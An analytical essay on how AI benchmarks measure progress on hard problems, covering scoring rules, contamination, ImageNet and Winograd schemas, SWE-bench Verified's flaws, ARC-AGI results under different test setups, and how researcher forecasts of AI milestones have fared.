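# Progress on hard AI problems and the supply of benchmarks that can measure it

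## Hard problems, benchmarks and the systems they test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmark scores are the main evidence of how fast AI is improving, and they sometimes change very quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence for machines, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard version of the test in November, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 81.2%. Interpreting such a jump requires some knowledge of what goes into a score and what people mean by a hard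 problem.

### What a benchmark consists of

In the classic form that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe, a benchmark has a problem to solve, a dataset split into a training part and a test part, a measure of success, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits from 1998. Each image is an item, the system under test has to name the digit, and the score is the average over all test items:

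score = (1/n) × Σ s(answerᵢ, labelᵢ)

Here n is the number of test items, and s is 1 if the system labels item i correctly and 0 otherwise. The average is a fair estimate of performance on new digits if the system has not trained on the test items, the items are independent draws from the same population as the new digits, and n is large enough.

Tests of current models need more machinery. One example is the ARC-AGI-3 game code-named tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Its instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and contain no rules or description of winning. Nothing on the grid changes until the model acts, and it is not penalised for time spent thinking. When the model reaches a level's winning state, the game program registers this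 and moves on to the next level.

The scoring rule then compares the model's action count with a human baseline. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the credit for a completed level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the baseline, roughly the median count among people who finished that level. If the baseline is 10, a model that needs 20 actions gets 25%. One that needs 50 gets 4%, and the official test stops the attempt at that point. Without the square, a model that took twice as many actions as the baseline would get 50%, which the designers thought too generous.

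Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, with weights of 1 to 5. A model that matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The benchmark score is the mean over all games.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public who came to a test centre in San Francisco and saw no game more than once. "Humans score 100%" means that at least two participants finished each game, not that a typical participant would finish them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest, the published counts add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. Nine of 13 people finished the game tu93, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck there, so a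 model that scores 100% has done better than the average participant.

Another part is the test setup, meaning the software, tools, instructions and budget that a model gets during the test. The setup can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored at best 62.7% with the standard setup, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning from turn to turn.

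Finally, some benchmarks keep part of their test data secret. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 secret ones, and only the secret games count for the official ranking. To show why, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Systems can also overfit in subtler ways. The foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose setups while looking at just three public games. One of these setups took the model Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In its prediction contest of 2006 to 2009, the film-rental company Netflix kept about three million ratings secret. It used half of them for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner, so that nobody could win by tuning an entry to the leaderboard.

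### Four senses of "hard"

In everyday use, a hard problem is one that people find hard. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, went unproved from 1859 until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge proved it working with Anthropic's model Claude. Exam-style benchmarks use a milder version of the same idea by testing models on questions that only trained people can answer.

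A problem can also be hard for current AI but easy for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving evolved so long ago that people do them without effort and overlook how much computation they take, whereas abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels difficult.

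The ARC tests are designed to expose the same kind of gap in reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states the design goal as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A person can solve a puzzle from the first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), in about 30 seconds, yet the test remained hard for AI for five years. Any claim that a test is hard for AI needs a date, because scores change, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 between March and November.

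Other problems are hard to check. A program can determine whether a maze game is over, but not whether a long legal analysis is sound, and a human grader may need days. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that this is becoming the most serious problem with testing, because models are starting to outdo the people who grade them. Using models as graders is of limited help. They favour their own output. Statisticians can correct for bias with a small number of human grades, but when the new model is at least as good as the grader, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

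Testing is also expensive. Each run of GPT-6 Astra on 55 of the secret ARC-AGI-3 games cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the setup and on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Its best standard run cost about $475 a game, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $13 per game attempted. The two most expensive runs both scored under 40%, lower than the best of the cheaper runs. To save money, ARC Prize stops attempts at five times the human action count.

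A problem is often hard in one of these senses and easy in another. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was manageable for ordinary people, nearly impossible for AI, trivial to check and expensive to run. A proof of a famous conjecture may take people a century to find, but a computer may be able to check it in minutes if someone writes it in a language that a proof-checking program can read. So the claim that AI now solves hard problems could mean several things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

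### From speech tests to language models

Researchers did not always settle questions by score. In the mid-1980s many funders were reluctant to pay for AI research because its results had often fallen short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation to address this. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), describes how Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to prepare shared speech recordings, and judged a 1986 programme by how well its systems recognised them. A prototype of the first dataset, TIMIT, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. It held 6,300 utterances from 630 speakers and already had separate training and test parts.

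In the common task method, everyone works on the same data and task and reports the same score, so anyone can compare the results. Freiesleben and Zezulka find most of its principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition by Bill Highleyman, who mailed the dataset to other researchers, but the method became a norm only with DARPA's funding.

Accounts differ on how the early tests affected the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 DARPA speech benchmark on which the AI of the time could not beat simple statistical methods, and says this result helped cause a long funding drought. Barocas and colleagues say the drought came first and credit the tests with reviving funding. Their order fits the dates better, though both accounts could be true if the tests discredited one school of research and helped justify another.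 Barocas and colleagues also quote Kenneth Ward Church as saying that researchers who had objected to a test twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

In computer vision the shared task was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that some 49,000 online workers labelled. In its yearly contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, systems sorted images into 1,000 categories, more than 100 of them dog breeds. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin, and the field turned to deep learning. According to Hardt's essay, later research found that the ranking of models on ImageNet carries over well to other data but the accuracy figures do not. A benchmark of this kind is thus better evidence that one model beats another than that a model is right 90% of the time, though forecasters mostly want to know how often a model is right.

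Language models make even the rankings less reliable. They train on huge collections of web text, so outsiders cannot know whether a model has already seen the test items or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. They can also be applied to almost any task, which has led benchmark designers to pool many tasks into one ranking. Pooled rankings are less stable, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

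### Chat models, reasoning models and agents

The systems under test have changed as much as the tests. A base language model has learned to continue a text. Further training turns it into a chat model, which answers questions and follows instructions but starts on its answer immediately. A reasoning model writes out a long stretch of working before it answers, in which it can try an approach and drop it. OpenAI's o1 and o3 introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper credits them with the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1, where base models still did poorly in March 2026. An agent works through a task in many steps, uses tools such as a command line, and sees the result of each step before it chooses the next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play ARC-AGI-3 this way. Each one makes a few moves to test a guess about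 the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available after the model's limited working memory has filled up. The underlying model learns nothing permanent from the test games, so everything the agent learns is kept in these files.

Reasoning models improve faster in some subjects than in others. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that they can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and there is an exact check of correctness that developers can use in training. If that is right, models should solve problems that are hard for people but easy to check sooner than problems that are hard to check, and successes in mathematics and programming are weak evidence about fields such as legal judgement.

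### What forecasters want to know

People who forecast when AI will reach some ability rely mainly on benchmark trends, so they need benchmarks on which scores can change. ARC-AGI-3 was of little use to them at launch because the four frontier models on the official ranking scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. These scores were too close together to rank the models with any confidence and too close to zero to extrapolate. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) notes that the best verified score was still only 7.78% in July. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

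A test that everyone passes is no better at showing differences in performance. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so effort mattered. On the setup that preserves the model's reasoning, they were all between 96.7% and 99.9%. From those scores alone, a reader would conclude that effort makes almost no difference.

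Forecasters have reason to ask whether AI is solving problems that were hard before anyone built a test around them, or mainly getting better at tests. They also need to know whether the remaining problems are harder than recent gains suggest, because extrapolating from past scores would then predict progress too early. A third question is whether usable hard benchmarks are running out, which could leave further progress unmeasured. Finally, forecasters need to consider how many people are working on the unsolved problems, which depends partly on how easily shared datasets, models and test software let newcomers enter the field.

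## When a hard problem counts as solved

Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that researchers now consider it essentially "solved". That could mean that there is little room left to improve on these test images. It could also mean that computers can read handwritten digits in general, including smudged or touching ones. Or it could mean that a post office can use machines instead of paid staff to read postcodes.

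Saying that an AI system has solved a hard problem can mean three things, which people often confuse. A system has *passed a benchmark* if its score in a stated test setup reaches a stated threshold, such as the human baseline. It has *acquired the ability* if it would also do well on other reasonable tests of the same ability, including tests written after its training. It *handles the problem in practice* if people who have the problem can give it to the system and get results they accept, at a cost and error rate they can tolerate. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a translation program that gets one sentence in ten wrong may be much worse than human translators, but it is good enough for someone who only wants the gist of a foreign news story.

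### From a score to an ability

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is used to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the reasoning from a score to a conclusion as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measured score, I is the conclusion, and A is whatever else has to be true for the conclusion to follow. Suppose M is the 99.87% on MNIST and I is "this system reads handwritten digits as well as people do". A then has to include at least two assumptions. Naming one neatly cropped digit must cover what people mean by reading digits (content validity), and the result must hold for digits from other sources (external validity). They advise writing down the conclusion first, listing the assumptions it needs, looking for evidence on each, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

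Claims about practical use also need consequential validity, meaning the score must reflect how errors affect the people who rely on the system. A weather model with the lowest average error may be the wrong choice for a flood agency if it does badly on the few days with extreme rain.

Concluding from a low score that an AI model lacks an ability also requires assuming that nothing else about the test explains the failure. A similar question arose in the Fragile Families Challenge, where researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives and every model did badly. Some of the researchers wondered whether lives are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka answer that one would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a small sample or unmeasured predictors.

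When test items appear in the training data, a model's score can overstate its ability. *Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, describes a simple case from computer vision. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, had duplicates in the training set. Without the duplicates, some models' performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms.

Duplicate images are fairly easy to find. With language models the exposure can be less direct, because a model may have been trained on a discussion of an item, or on many items in the same style, but not on the item itself. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a sign of such exposure. The ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows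 that the format was familiar to the model, though not that it had memorised any answers. Familiarity with the format matters because the test is meant to measure how well a system copes with the unfamiliar.

### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" obviously refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They named the test after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

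Levesque and colleagues had good reason to think the test needed common sense. Grammar does not help, since "it" could refer to either noun. The two sentences differ by a single word, so a program that always picks the more common noun will get one right and the other wrong. A reader seems to need to know that large objects do not fit into small containers. They also asked for schemas that nobody could answer by counting which words occur together on the web. They offered the test as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine can do well by dodging questions.

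In a 2016 contest, the best entry got 58% right, not far above guessing. Three years later, several systems scored above 90%, close to human scores. They were large language models that had learned from huge amounts of text before researchers trained them further on many sentences of the same type.

Much of that extra training came from *WinoGrande* (2019), for which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 new problems from online workers. They suspected that the original items contained unintended clues, so they used a program to filter out problems that a simple classifier could answer from word associations. On the remaining problems, the best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94%. After training on WinoGrande, the same kind of model scored 90.1% on the original test. Sakaguchi and colleagues took this as a warning that researchers were probably overestimating the models'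 common sense.

In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave a model credit only if it got both sentences of a pair right. A program that picks the same answer for both sentences scores 50% under ordinary scoring but zero under this rule, and random guessing scores 25%. The popular language models of the time did no better than chance under the stricter rule when they had no extra training on such sentences.

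Contamination seems to have had only a small effect. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers found 132 of the schemas in the training text, in a different format. Leaving out the suspect items lowered the score by less than three points.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that AI had beaten the test without acquiring the common sense it was supposed to require. The evidence from Elazar and colleagues supports this conclusion for the models of 2019 to 2021. It is of little use for judging current models, which don't need training on thousands of pronoun puzzles first. The episode also shows how an argument about difficulty can fail. Levesque and colleagues reasoned that people use common sense to answer these questions. That is probably true, but it does not follow that every system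 that answers them must do so the same way.

### The ImageNet replication and the case for rankings

ImageNet raised a different worry. Researchers had tested new systems on the same photographs for years and kept the ones that scored best, so they may have gradually selected systems that suited those photographs but were no better than earlier systems at recognising other photographs.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues tested whether models' accuracy on ImageNet carried over to new images. They built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equal to about five years of progress. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point a model gained over another on the old test came with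 slightly more than a point on the new one.

That pattern is evidence against overfitting. If later models had improved by fitting peculiarities of the old images, they should have lost more accuracy than earlier models on the new ones. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder, and showed that the size of the drop depended heavily on how they chose images. When they kept only the images whose labels human annotators agreed on most, the drop disappeared. A later reanalysis by Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the original 11.7-point drop to a statistical bias in how the new set was matched to the old one, leaving only about 3.6 points unexplained. Liao and colleagues list similar findings of little or no overfitting, despite years of reuse, on MNIST, the Netflix Prize data and more than 100 contests on the data science platform Kaggle.

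Moritz Hardt's research group then made a much larger change by building ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet only in its size and number of categories, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A program picked ImageNot's images from a noisy web crawl using only the text around them, whereas people had carefully curated ImageNet. The popular vision models ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each model's relative improvement over its predecessors also carried over.

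Hardt argues that benchmarks mainly establish rankings. An accuracy figure depends on accidents such as who chose the photographs and how careful the annotators were. These accidents tend to raise or lower all the models' scores together, so the ranking holds even when the scores change. Researchers need the ranking to decide which of two methods to build on.

A small calculation shows why even sloppy labels can leave a ranking intact. Take questions with two possible answers, and suppose that the answer key is wrong on a random fraction e of them. A model with true accuracy p then has an expected score of

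p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

because it gets credit when both it and the key are right, and also when both are wrong. With e = 0.2, a model that is really 90% accurate scores 74%, and one that is 80% accurate scores 68%. Both figures are far off, but the better model still wins, and it does so for any error rate below one half. Hardt's group proved a stronger result, that with unreliable annotators it is best to collect only one label per item. The annotators' time is better spent on more items than on second opinions about the same ones.

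The calculation depends on the answer key's errors being unrelated to the models. If one model had helped write the key, its mistakes would match the key's, and it would get credit for them.

Hardt's argument makes it harder to say what AI has solved, because "solved" is a claim about a level of performance, and the level is the part of a benchmark result that transfers least well to other settings.

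### SWE-bench Verified and working code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the model gets an earlier version of a project's code and a user's report of a problem, and has to change the code to fix the problem. A grading program then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the project's own programmers fixed the problem and passed afterwards, so it checks the repair. The second group passed both before and after that fix, so it checks that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test in both groups passes.

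OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after removing tasks that its reviewers considered impossible, and developers began to quote scores on it whenever they launched a model. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended dropping it. According to Useful Machines' summary of the audit behind the decision, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found material faults in the tests or problem description in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark). The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the share of faulty problems among the remaining 362 could be quite different.

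Some of the faulty tests rejected code that worked. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors, the tests call a new function by a name that appears nowhere in the problem report. A programmer could fix the problem correctly and still fail for choosing another name. Researchers have also found errors in the answer key of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had been exposed to the tasks in training, since the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI found that leading models, including its competitors', could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem report for some tasks.

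Bad tests lower scores and exposure raises them, but together they cause a worse problem. A model can most easily guess an unstated function name if it has already seen it, so it can gain points on the last few unsolved items through exposure that it could not have gained through skill. A rise from 75% to 80% might then mean that the model programs better or that it remembers more, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

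The recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, has longer and more realistic tasks but is graded on the same principle. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A change to a software project can pass even a flawless set of tests and still be rejected, because the project's maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and solves the underlying problem instead of its symptom. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

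To allow for inconsistency among maintainers, METR also had them review the original human fixes, and they accepted about two thirds. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The models also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share of model fixes that maintainers accept has probably changed since. But the result fits the definitions, because these systems could repair code and the benchmark score overstated how often a project could simply accept the repair.

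### ARC-AGI

The three ARC-AGI benchmarks come from one organisation with one stated aim, which makes them a useful series for asking what a pass means.

In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the secret tasks, and at least one of them solved each task. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle or makes a rule depend on context. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved each task in the final set. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still grids with games that come without instructions, so a model has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and then plan.

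AI models improved faster on each version of ARC-AGI than on the one before. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o still scored only about 5% in 2024, before OpenAI's o3 passed 75% that December. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By that December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a task. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026, fifteen months after the benchmark's release, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November. On ARC-AGI-3, scores in the standard setup rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months.

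ARC-AGI-1 is saturated and can no longer separate the best models. Ten entries in *Results* all score 98.5% on it, while the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Systems with limited computing power caught up as well. In ARC Prize's yearly contest, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. Frieder reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard by running an openly available model on four modest graphics chips for twelve hours. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that its makers trained from scratch and that scored 35.69% there.

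Results like the last one make it harder to read an ARC-AGI-2 score as a measure of general reasoning, since a model of that size presumably cannot do much else. The start-up Poetiq faced the same objection in 2025 over a system that had a language model write, run, check and repair a program for each puzzle. The Decoder reported that an observer said this might not transfer to anything outside ARC-AGI, and that the company replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was general. Results on unrelated tasks could settle the question in a way that an ARC-AGI-2 score cannot. Far more such results exist for the large commercial models, which developers sell for almost every kind of work, than for contest entries.

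### Why one model scored both 70.3% and 100%

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100% in an adapted one. The difference lies mostly in what the model can remember.

Most of a reasoning model's working stays private. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that the standard setup discarded this private reasoning after every move. On the next move, the model could see its past moves and the short notes it had written, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The setup also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That limit leaves room for only about 42 game screens, even at one character for each of a screen's 4,096 cells.

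OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and it had the model summarise old parts of the conversation instead of losing them. ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra in a similar adapted setup, and Faisal gives the corresponding figures for two more models:

| Model (2026) | Games | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
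| GPT-6 Astra (September) | secret | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | secret | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | secret | 70.3% | 100% |

The better memory also let GPT-6 Astra use fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On the games it completed in both setups, ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one. Oddly, GPT-6 Astra did better in the standard setup with its hidden reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with a little of it (17.5%). The reason may be that a model with no hidden reasoning has none to lose between moves, which would fit OpenAI's explanation.

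The case for the standard setup is fairness. In a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize said that official scores use the same approach for everyone and exclude company-specific settings. It has also argued that a truly general system should cope with this setup, since the model gets all the information it needs and only has to choose what to write down. Choosing what to write down is also an ability, and judging by its score of 70.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra does not seem fully reliable at it.

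The case for the adapted setup is that it is closer to how people play and how customers use the model. The human participants had no notepad or programming tools, but they kept their memory between moves. The adapted score is the better measure of whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled, which seems right.

Mixing scores from the standard and adapted setups causes confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that this was the adapted score and that the benchmark's own software gave 62.7%. The objection is correct, but the headline is wrong to dismiss the model's contribution. The best score of an OpenAI model in the standard setup rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. The setup had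 stayed the same, so those 55 points came from the newer model. The adapted setup added another 37 points. It had raised GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, so better memory was not enough without a better model.

The July figure, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the official ranking, had misled people in the other direction. While the model stood at that score, Zeng and colleagues got it to 95.35% on the public games by having it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. The higher figure overstates the system's ability, because the public games are easier and Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun the games that went badly, then kept the better result. Even so, anyone who took 7.8% as an upper bound on what the model could do with such games was badly wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka warn about this mistake in the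 Fragile Families case. The forgetful setup could have explained the failure, and few people had ruled that out.

The choice of setup also changes the ranking. In the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. *Results* reports 97.72% for Fable 5.2, apparently from an adapted setup, slightly behind GPT-6.2's 100%. Hardt's evidence for stable rankings comes from changing the images while every model performed the same simple task on them. It does not cover a change in what the models can remember, which may help one company's product more than another's.

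GPT-6 Astra finished the games, and in the adapted setup it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI, and has said that Astra meets the standard. It has also said that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, and that the result does not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

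The ability to work out a goal can be narrow. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can discover a game's unstated goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every game. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model finds it extremely hard to tell what its user wanted, and that most feedback on it has been negative. This is one commentator's reading of early reactions, which is much weaker evidence than a controlled test. But the two findings are compatible, because a game moves to the next level when the model guesses its goal correctly, while users often give no such signal until the work is done.

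### When new criteria are fair

Critics are sometimes right that a test never measured the ability it was supposed to, even if they say so only after a machine passes it, and it is possible to tell when they are right. People who follow AI often complain that these critics are moving the goalposts, because the test had been treated for years as proof that machines lacked the ability.

A new criterion is legitimate, rather than an excuse for rejecting a result, if it follows from a definition of the ability that predates the result or responds to a fault in the test that anyone can verify without knowing who passed. It should also specify what result would satisfy it, and it should not disqualify people or be unfair to apply to them.

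ARC Prize does well by this standard. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a saturated score would not prove AGI, so it had not changed its position when it repeated this in September. OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified also holds up, because a programmer can open the pylint task and see the problem.

The verdict on the Winograd schemas is more mixed. Levesque and colleagues required from the start that word statistics not be enough to solve them. Scoring by pairs is a natural way to enforce that, so the critics of 2021 were applying the original idea more strictly. But saying that a system passed without common sense is of limited use unless one also says which test would show common sense.

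The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive and said he felt vindicated, since the system builds such models as it plays. He also said that the result is not proof of AGI, and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The prediction is fair because it could turn out to be wrong, but it would be more useful if it listed the tasks and gave a date.

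Companies can make excuses too, usually about low scores. One way to test an objection is to ask whether the company would have raised it about a high score. It is hard to imagine OpenAI investigating the ARC-AGI-3 software if GPT-5.6 Sol had come first. But its complaint was still sound, because OpenAI identified the two settings, showed what each did and pointed out that its products already used different ones.

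The threshold for counting a problem as solved can change unnoticed, just as the test can. On ARC-AGI-3, 100% means matching the typical successful player on every level, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A critic who says that a model scoring 70% on the harder secret games has not learned to play them is applying a standard that most people would not meet.

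The next case is ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027 to test what the organization calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Closing that gap could be a legitimate new criterion or an excuse not to count the problem as solved. Much depends on whether ARC Prize says, before any model takes the test, what score would persuade it that the gap has closed.

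## Hard tasks listed in advance, and how forecasts of them turned out

Stating in advance what would count as success also guards against selective memory. People remember chess and Go as hard tasks for computers because computers eventually mastered them, so these examples don't show how many other tasks are still out of reach. A list written beforehand includes the tasks AI still can't do, so it shows what share AI has mastered. In 2016 AI researchers forecast when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and by 2023 it could do about 11 of them. Someone relying on memory would probably recall a few of the 11 and none of the other 21.

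A harder list would have given a fraction lower than one third, so that figure is not a success rate for hard problems in general. The forecast dates are more informative because they record how hard people who knew the field thought each task was at the time. Readers can check whether AI did each task sooner or later than those people expected.

### The surveys of AI researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors in 2016, and 352 replied (21%). They asked a random subset of at least 24 respondents about each task.

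Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within a stated number of years. The two versions should have produced consistent answers, but they did not. For example, the median respondent to the first version gave AI an even chance of composing a top-40 pop song within ten years, while the median respondent to the second put the chance at 27.5% over the same period. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions.

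On those averages, the researchers expected 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. They thought the video game Angry Birds would be the easiest, taking three years. Grace (2017) lists the four tasks they placed more than ten years away in both versions: translating an unknown language from a single bilingual text, writing a New York Times bestseller, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest for undergraduates, and finding and proving publishable theorems.

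Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two later rounds. The 2023 round drew on six publication venues instead of two and added seven tasks, and each task got about 250 estimates. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. All three surveys also had questions about AI outperforming people at everything:

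| Survey | Respondents | Tasks | Even chance that AI beats people at every task | Even chance that AI can take over every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 32 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 32 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 39 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the last two columns should be close. They are at least about 70 years apart in every round, which suggests that most respondents had no settled view about the distant future. The specific tasks are a better test of their judgement. Grace wrote in July 2025, in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results of a further round, held in 2024, should be out soon.

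### Eight of the tasks

The writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 forecasts task by task in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). The dates below are his, and some differ by a few years from the averages that Grace and colleagues published because he used only the answers to the "in what year" version of the question.

| Task | Even chance by (2016 survey) | Even chance by (2022 survey) | Outcome |
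| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019, on time |
| Write readable code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021, early |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 or soon after |
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 2024 | Late: not yet in 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Late: not yet in 2023 |
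| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026, about 25 years early |
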